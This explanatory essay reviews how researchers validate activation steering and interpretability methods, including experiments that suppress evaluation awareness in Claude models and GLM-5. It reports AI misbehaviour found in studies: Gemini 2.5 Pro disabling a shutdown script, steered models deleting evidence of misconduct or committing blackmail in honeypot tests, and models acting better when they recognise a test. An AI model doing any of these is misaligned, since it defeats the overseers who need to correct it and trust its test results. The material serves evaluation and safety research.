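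In the other three models, every method reduced safety under jailbreaks, by between 5 and 18 points. The models still mostly refused ordinary harmful requests, partly because Goyal and Daumé had chosen the steering strength to balance answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones. They did not use jailbreaks to choose it, so the jailbreaks are the more independent test.

Goyal and Daumé also plotted the activations and found that harmful requests with jailbreaks lie close to harmless ones, so a push towards answering harmless requests would also affect the jailbreaks. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on a two-dimensional plot of activations that have many more dimensions. The experiments cover only one behaviour, in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

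### Whether a prompt would do

People can ask a model to be less biased without identifying any features. Anthropic ran a small comparison using prompts that gave Claude different opinions on abortion. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% with a moderate prompt for abortion rights to 83.0% with a moderate prompt against abortion. A stronger anti-abortion prompt produced only 68.05%, so the effects of prompts aren't always predictable either.

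The abortion prompts also raised the share of anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.45%. This side effect was half the size of the intended effect. The proportion was similar for the pro-life feature, which had a side effect of 21.6 points and an intended effect of 50. The model may associate the two opinions, as many of the people who wrote its training data do. If so, the feature's effect on immigration answers is weak evidence that the autoencoder failed to isolate the right concept.

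*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, on two Gemma models. The researchers took 500 concepts per task from the published names of autoencoder features and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored the answers for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoder features did worse than a simple difference of average activations.

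Part of that failure came from the features' names. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) renamed features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also removed features that had little effect on the output and tuned the strength of each remaining one. Steering with these features then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still not as well as prompting. This was an easier test than *AxBench* because the procedure also chose which concepts to try. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reason to expect prompting to do better, but it doesn't help someone choose between prompting and steering.

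Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate the internal effect of a prompt. The edit compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and at giving a model a persona, but prompting remains better for complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was still the strongest method on *AxBench*, but the paper's steering method beat it on benchmarks for truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. A developer therefore has to compare steering with prompting on the specific behaviour they want to change.

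### Judging interpretability by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues for the pragmatic position that Joshi and colleagues criticise, which includes comparing methods with simple baselines such as prompts. DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, and concluded that this had taught them little about what the tools were good for. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on autoencoder features to generalise better to new kinds of input, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

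The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt giving shutdown priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. They also warn against optimising too hard for a proxy for the real goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

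Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate achievements. If researchers have to outperform prompting to continue a line of work, the surviving projects will be those that improve the metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Another critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their discoveries would be useful for.

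Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and notes that the task can itself test understanding, for example by having researchers predict what an intervention will do. This answers much of Yogesh's objection, provided that researchers count a correct prediction as a success even when a prompt would have changed the model more easily. Anthropic could have set such a task by writing down the expected effect of each of the 29 features before steering. The prediction for "Gender bias awareness" might well have been wrong, which would have been informative regardless of how well a prompt reduced bias.

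## Steering a model not to notice that it is being tested

Evaluators also steer models to find out how they already behave. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so the test can overstate how safe the model is. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Some look for a direction in the model's activations that represents it, subtract that direction during the test, and check whether the model behaves worse.

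Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80% of its responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. In January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many such remarks from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments (Ivanov, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*).

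This kind of steering is harder to check than an edited fact. Nobody has a record of what Sonnet 4.5 does in a honeypot when it takes the situation to be real, so there is no right answer to compare with the steered behaviour. If misbehaviour rises, steering may have uncovered a tendency that the test had missed, or it may have created one. The case for the first explanation rests largely on the control directions.

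### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with names such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training, and the researchers found the other six by ad hoc methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts. For one, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

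They then pushed the activations away from each vector at every token, choosing the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour in the honeypots stayed at zero with some vectors and rose to between 1% and 5% with others, with a maximum of 8–9%. Ten random features, applied at the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour.

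The random features are evidence against the explanation that any strong steering makes the model misbehave, but there were only ten of them. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the lowest possible p-value with ten controls is 1/11, or about 0.09. If a quarter of all features could cause some misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, at strengths that were chosen to make effects visible. The random features matched the length of the other features but not of the vectors from prompt pairs, so those vectors had no matching control.

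In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it gets a chance to delete the incriminating files unobserved. Without steering, the model refused at length and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic took this as a sign that unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the original refusal. It also considered that the steering might have made the model take every available action or impaired its reasoning.

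Alternatively, the vectors may mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting one also subtracts the other. Anthropic thought this less likely because the prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad conduct.

One of its checks involved no steering. The researchers drew ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the remaining responses, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted which ones would be unethical, even when it was measured on the prompt alone. This check is useful because it covers the model's normal behaviour, which can't be observed directly in a steering experiment. But the prediction was only slightly better than chance, so these features explain little of the difference between ethical and unethical responses.

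### Trains as a control for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with a better kind of control. The four awareness vectors and the control vectors all came from contrasting prompts, but the control prompts were pairs of sentences with no bearing on safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting that kept strange outputs negligible.

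In conversations run by an automated auditor, only the vector that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. It made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mostly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whatever the researchers subtracted.

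Anthropic gives two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than ordinary tests suggest. Or it may spot misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case the steering disabled a safeguard that also works in real conversations. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because less awareness would lead to more cooperation under either one.

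The researchers also tried to measure the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail response. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, but the oracle still found unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of responses. This measure probably overstates unspoken awareness, because a response counted as aware if the oracle mentioned a test at any of the 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, independently of each other, 64% of responses with no awareness would count as aware. In a reply to Ivanov, one commenter adds that the oracle might itself infer that there is a test from activations that represent only a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail.

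Later in 2026, Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.7. The effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models but still modest. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always express, and introduced more detailed ways of measuring it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, includes its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If a model can control its reasoning well, a fall in the test awareness it expresses is weaker evidence that steering has worked.

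### A book on the top shelf

Outsiders cannot steer Claude because its weights are not public. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore repeated the Opus 4.6 experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. Smith describes the work in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, but the article is marked as AI-generated and gives no rates, so its details deserve some caution.

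The team tested steering in the blackmail scenario and used mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that it had not broken the model. One control vector came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often remarked that the situation was a test.

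Smith seems wrong to conclude that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral. A control only has to be unrelated to the concept, and the book vector showed how large an effect such a vector can have. Without it, the team might have credited the other vector's whole effect to evaluation awareness. The right response is to use many unrelated pairs and check whether the intended vector's effect stands out from theirs. The team tested numerous controls, so the book vector may be an extreme case, and the "several" controls reported for Opus 4.6 may be too few to find the extremes.

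The result also weakens Anthropic's argument that its vectors are unlikely to carry ethical content because the prompts mention none. The sentences about shelves don't mention blackmail either, yet the vectors made from them still affected it. The first-order estimate that Tanyel and Ayvaz applied to patches implies that almost any vector changes a behaviour at least a little, and that reversing the vector reverses the effect. This would explain why the two shelf vectors had opposite effects. The estimate did not always hold in GLM-5, where stronger steering sometimes had less effect. One vector reduced mentions of tests and also reduced misbehaviour in the responses that didn't mention tests, although suppressing awareness should have increased misbehaviour.

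According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour during tests and outside them. The results for Opus 4.6 are also better than those for GLM-5 in one respect, because one awareness vector exceeded the controls.

Random noise can be a much weaker control than a vector made from a pair of sentences. A vector made from two sentences lies along directions that the model uses to represent text, whereas most random directions in a large activation space probably have little effect on its behaviour. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader increased misbehaviour in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly reduced it in the blackmail scenario. A commenter repeated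 the work with a vector of Gaussian noise, which left behaviour near its baseline. That model was a version of Qwen, so the comparison with GLM-5 is loose.

### Models with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Hua and colleagues supplied the missing right answer by training a model to behave differently in tests. They trained Llama Nemotron 49B on documents that described it as using Python type hints when evaluated but not when deployed. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data each variable holds. Other documents described a cue that always means the model is being tested. They then trained the model further to write the hints in tests.

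The researchers had trained the model to write type hints when it was being tested, so they knew that successful steering should make it stop, even when a cue indicated a test. The steered model did stop. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before this extra training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the trained habit. This is much better evidence than a rise in misbehaviour that could have had many causes.

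Hua and colleagues' experiment validates the method on one planted behaviour, but there are reasons to doubt that ordinary models are similar. Developers don't give the models they release one cue that always means a test. A model may pick up many small signs, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient chance to cheat, and may represent them in several ways. Type hints also have nothing to do with ethics, so the experiment could not show whether a vector that suppresses awareness of being tested also weakens a model's objections to blackmail.

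Two of the four awareness vectors for Opus 4.6 used prompts from Hua and colleagues. In the automated audits, those vectors had much smaller effects than the contrast between testing and conversation, even on how often the model mentioned tests. The vector that the book on the shelf matched in GLM-5 also came from these prompts. Prompts that suppress awareness in a model with a known answer therefore may not suppress it in other models. If a vector does not reduce awareness, a low rate of misbehaviour under steering is not reassuring.

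The direction of the effect may also differ between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) used probes to find activations related to test awareness in several open models, then steered towards and away from them. Compliance with harmful requests rose in some models and fell in others. An evaluator who expects misbehaviour to rise, and treats any rise as a discovery, could be relying on an assumption that doesn't hold for the model being tested.

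*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a known marker that depends on whether a prompt looks like an evaluation, so steering can be compared with ordinary instructions. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every data set, and none of the steering vectors worked as well. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. The same ambiguity may affect steering vectors, since a "conversation" can also be a "test".

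A plain statement may work less well on a model that has reason to doubt it, so evaluators can also remove whatever gives the test away, which requires no theory about the activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

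Steering could also reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* cites evidence that models can detect steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering with a single vector may soon fail on more capable models, including when it is used to reduce evaluation awareness. This is more a warning than a finding, because the argument relies on an analogy with intrusive thoughts in people.

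### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

The usual random control has the same length as the real vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, argue that this is the wrong thing to match, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They measure the disturbance on neutral text that has nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For each neutral prompt, they compare the model's predictions for the next 16 tokens with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small push of strength *c* along a vector *v*, it is approximately

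KL ≈ ½*c*²(*v*ᵀ*Fv*)

where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction.

Suppose two vectors have length 1, and *v*ᵀ*Fv* is 4 for the real vector and 0.04 for a random one. At equal strength, the real vector disturbs neutral text a hundred times as much, and it might change the target behaviour more for that reason alone. To bring both to a KL of 0.1, the experimenter would use a strength of about 0.22 for the real vector and 2.2 for the random one. Luo and colleagues set the strength of every vector this way, with a KL between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change.

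This might also help with an objection from the replies to Ivanov. Steering tends to make a model less capable, and some kinds of misbehaviour may require capability, so a steered model could look safe because it is impaired. One commenter proposed controls that impair performance equally. Matching KL on neutral text approximates this, though two vectors that change 16 tokens equally could still affect a long task differently.

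### Three families of controls

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They built the vector by averaging the differences in layer 28 activations between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts in 128 pairs. They measured its effect as the change in the gap between the logits of two fixed answers, which averaged 4.23. They compared this with 320 controls from each of three families, and had chosen the controls, the test and the threshold of p < 0.01 in advance.

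| Family | How each control is made | Controls with a larger effect | Adjusted p | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A direction drawn from the whole activation space | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main directions | A random mix of the eight directions along which the activations vary most | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Flipped pairs | The same 128 differences, each reversed or not by a coin toss, then averaged | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

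The flipped pairs are the strictest comparison because they keep the texts, the activations and the averaging, and scramble only which text in each pair counts as sycophantic. The real vector narrowly failed this test. Four of the 320 controls had larger effects, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(320 + 1). If only two had, the vector would have passed. A researcher who had used only random directions, as many do, would have reported that the effect was specific to sycophancy.

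The procedure also required that steering not do too much harm on the questions where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects had to be better than in the controls. The vector failed this test against all three families of controls. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for the vector, not as evidence against it.

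### When the control resembles the real vector

The four flipped controls that beat the real vector were close copies of it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Reversing each pair's difference at random does not reliably remove the original direction. In the extreme case where all 128 differences are the same vector *d*, reversing some of them and averaging would give a multiple of *d*. After the experimenter adjusts the strength, the control would be either *d* or its exact opposite (or zero, in a rare tie). Nearly half the controls would then have the same effect as the real vector, so the real vector could never pass the test.

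In general, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*) / rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖)

where *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, *u* is the direction of the real vector, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The more the pairs agree, the closer *A* gets to 1 and the harder the test becomes. Adding pairs doesn't solve this, because their number cancels out of the formula. For the sycophancy vector, *A* was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated such controls for 21 combinations of texts, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, and the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

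They did this analysis after seeing the result and kept the original verdict. The p-value is still valid if, without a real effect, the labels in each pair of texts could just as well have been swapped. But failing to beat near-copies of a vector is weak evidence that the vector is unspecific, so they recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value.

The 960 controls also show that a direction only roughly similar to the real vector can have much of its effect. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those with about 0.7 had 91%. Even the random directions, at nearly right angles to it, averaged 26.5%. The sign mattered, since reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90. But many quite different directions would also have looked like an anti-sycophancy vector, so outperforming random directions does not distinguish this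 vector from them. These figures come from one layer of one model.

Because the procedure had rejected every vector, Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls to check whether any vector could pass. A vector meant to make the model continue English text in French passed every part of the procedure in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held when the assumption about labels was slightly relaxed.

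The positive controls used a different version of the coin toss, which reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, so whatever all the pairs have in common cancels. In the extreme case above, nothing would be left of the control. The positive controls therefore show that a vector can pass the procedure with balanced controls, but not that the sycophancy vector could have passed the version used to test it.

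### Less sycophancy or more disagreement

Comparing a vector with random directions cannot show that the vector is mislabeled. In the sycophancy pairs, the non-sycophantic text always began with "No" and the sycophantic text with "Yes". A vector made from these pairs could represent disagreement, and it would outperform random directions just as easily.

Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each in one version where the user is right and one where the user is wrong. They scored the answers in two ways in each of two models. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, the figure a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. This pattern is consistent with steering making the model disagree with the user regardless of the facts.

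Even in the fourth case, Qwen with scores for complete answers, the share of correct choices when the user was wrong fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%. But when three people rated the models' written answers, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct statements to mistaken users by 17 points and did no harm when the user was right. Qwen showed no clear improvement. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters for its ratings to be conclusive.

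Evaluators could use the same kind of mirrored test for evaluation awareness. If a vector only removes a model's recognition of tests, subtracting it should change little in situations that the model already takes to be real. If the model becomes more willing to do harm there, subtracting the vector has changed more than awareness. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 include something close to this. In a test about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, and subtracting the awareness vectors left misbehaviour at zero. This is some evidence that the vectors don't simply make the model less ethical. The evidence would be stronger if a less ethical model were known to misbehave in this scenario, and if failing to mention a test were a more reliable sign that the model hadn't recognised one.

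## Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Evaluators who steer a model during a safety test don't know how it should behave afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a task where two rules fit all the training data, then testing the edited model on data where the rules give different answers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier that could use a person's gender to guess their profession. In their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person inspects the features behind a classifier's answers and removes those that look irrelevant to the task.

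### Two rules that agree in training

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can classify every training example correctly by learning either profession or gender. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

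Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They estimated which sparse autoencoder features most affected the classifier's answers on the training biographies, and found 67. They interpreted each feature by looking at the texts from a general collection that activated it most and the tokens it made more or less likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the same biased biographies.

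| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 features, chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
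| Ideal: trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A perfect profession classifier's predictions would match gender 50% of the time. Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method whose classifier uses only how closely a text's representation matches each concept in a list.

The first two columns also give the accuracy on each half of the test set, because an answer about a female professor or a male nurse always matches exactly one of the two labels. SHIFT raised profession accuracy from about 24% to 84% on female professors and male nurses, and lowered it from about 99% to 92% on male professors and female nurses. The training set contained only the latter two groups, so an ordinary held-out test, using new biographies from the same groups, would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

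The test is independent because Marks and colleagues used no labels from the balanced set when they chose features with SHIFT. If they had mistaken profession features for gender features, the edit would have lowered profession accuracy. Their judgments also worked at least as well as using labels to select features. Choosing the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced set gave the same overall accuracy but lower accuracy in the worst-performing group.

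The experiment was not blind, however, because the researchers had put the misleading cue in the data themselves. SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the cue beforehand, so a stronger test would give the features to someone who hadn't been told what was wrong with the data.

The result also doesn't establish that each ablated feature is labelled correctly. The researchers removed all 55 together, so a few could be mislabelled, or do nothing, without changing the total effect much. Even calling them all "gender" features is a stronger claim than the result requires.

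### Gender or gendered words

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that ablating only ten of the 55 features gave most of the improvement. These ten come from the embeddings, before the first layer has moved any information between tokens, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Ablating them gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating the other 45.

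The post also describes a method that needs no autoencoder, which is to delete pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and then train a classifier on the biased set. With a classifier that used layer 1 of the model, this gave an accuracy of 93.7%, with 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues' classifier used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, so the simple method equals SHIFT only if the developer can also choose a better layer.

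Deleting words requires knowing what the cue is, whereas SHIFT could reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. But if SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. The post finds more fault with the task than with the method, and suggests trying SHIFT on tasks where deleting words is unlikely to work, such as improving a probe for deception or making a reward model less sycophantic.

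### Automating the judgment

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turned SHIFT into a score for autoencoders:

score = (*A* ablated − *A* biased) / (*A* ideal − *A* biased)

Here *A* is accuracy on the balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the cue. Marks and colleagues' result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

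Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human labels, even after the researchers revised the prompt in response to disagreements. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The researchers therefore also tried a version that didn't use Claude's ratings. It trains a probe on the gender labels and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. The scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81.

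The version without a judge is faster, but it uses the gender labels to choose the features. A high score therefore supports the claim that the autoencoder separates gender from profession, without showing whether anyone can recognise those features by reading them. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, adopted this version, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it in November 2026.

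With a newer type of autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on professors and nurses by ablating features only in the residual stream at layer 4. This is some evidence that the method can work without the embedding features, though a layer 4 feature may still respond mainly to particular words. In Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the researchers ablated profession features and treated gender as the right answer. Accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%, so the features could evidently be used to remove either signal.

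A related test measures whether ablating the features for one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. Its results are less reassuring, because an untrained autoencoder with random weights did relatively well without Claude's filter. This was probably because about 9,000 of its features were active at once, in a model whose activations have only 2,304 dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to rank autoencoders, not to improve on concept erasure methods such as LEACE, so a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder is the best tool for removing a known cue.

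### Blocking a concept during training

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied a similar idea to training in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The researcher chooses directions that seem unrelated to what the model is meant to learn and projects them out of the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training data without them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same kind of projection on word vectors.

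One use of CAFT is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Questions on unrelated subjects are a fair test because the training data contain no right answers to them. But CAFT needs an autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret its features. Nobody has tested it across the range of models that paper covers, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

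Misalignment could also fall because the model has learned less of everything. To rule this out, an experimenter can check that the model still learns the intended task, and compare the result with the results of blocking random directions or, better, unrelated features that are equally active.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) carefully tests a similar method, which doesn't delete directions but discourages the model from strengthening chosen features. It selects the features on one set of data and evaluates the result on another, with several independent judges. Across six training subjects, blocking a fixed set of features reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming the intended task, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to slower learning. But the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, and there was some evidence that the model had started using other features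 or layers. The features can therefore control the behaviour without being the only way to produce it, and a developer who tested the model at only one point in training could miss the misalignment returning.

A simpler method to compare with is stopping the fine-tuning early, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends. This requires no interpretation, but it doesn't always hold up under adversarial prompts either. With early stopping, DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as a version fine-tuned on secure examples, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained version.

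CAFT was less successful in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations, even on unrelated text. The researchers tried to prevent this by subtracting a projection from the middle layer's activations throughout training. This reduced the traces modestly, but they remained substantial in every model. As with gender in word vectors, removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere.

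### Steering vectors on new prompts

Using a steering vector with a different prompt from the one that produced it creates a distribution shift. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such shifts on 40 data sets about traits such as sycophancy, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They made each vector from multiple-choice questions, then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait.

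The vectors often transferred reasonably well. The rank correlation between their effects on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the effects were weaker on average, and a few traits transferred badly. Transfer tended to be worse where the new instructions had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

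The results were less reliable for individual questions, even without a shift. On several data sets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these in the data used to make the vectors. Balancing a cue in that data therefore doesn't guarantee that the cue won't affect the edit.

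Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 such data sets to learn why some vectors are unreliable. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. Developers can check these two properties before steering, but they can't tell from either which concept the direction represents. Seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

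Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern for reasoning in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The researchers built vectors to make three models mention the hints, and tested each vector with other kinds of hint and other sets of questions.

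Steering reliably helped only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor's hint, steering increased the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) and 6 on difficult science questions (GPQA). On MMLU, the share of hint-following answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, while the model followed the hint about as often as before. This second result makes it less likely that steering simply drew the model's attention to the hint.

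The setting a vector came from had little influence on its effect. When Nguyen and colleagues moved a vector to a new setting, its effect there correlated strongly with that of the new setting's own vector (0.87 across hints, 0.97 across question sets) but only weakly with its effect in the original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Some vectors even worked in a new setting after having no effect in the one that produced them.

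The two high correlations are partly an artefact of measuring both effects on the same questions against the same unsteered responses. When the researchers measured the effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.75. Using fewer questions adds noise, and after the researchers corrected for this, both results were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for hints was imprecise.

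The hint vectors may transfer between question sets because they all represent a general tendency to mention hints. Alternatively, some settings may respond to many different steering vectors, in which case successful transfer is weak evidence of what a vector represents. The vectors' directions don't show which explanation is right. Three of the four hint vectors for Gemma-3 12B were fairly similar, but the BBH vector worked on other question sets even though it wasn't similar to those three. Steering with unrelated vectors in the same settings would help distinguish the explanations.

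### Choosing a shift that could refute the interpretation

New data tests an interpretation only if a rival interpretation predicts a different result. The researcher should name the rival first, then look for inputs where the two predict different results. Marks and colleagues' balanced set can distinguish "the classifier uses profession" from "the classifier uses gender" because it includes female professors and male nurses. Both interpretations predict the same results for male professors and female nurses, so new biographies of only these groups would not test them, even if written in a very different style.

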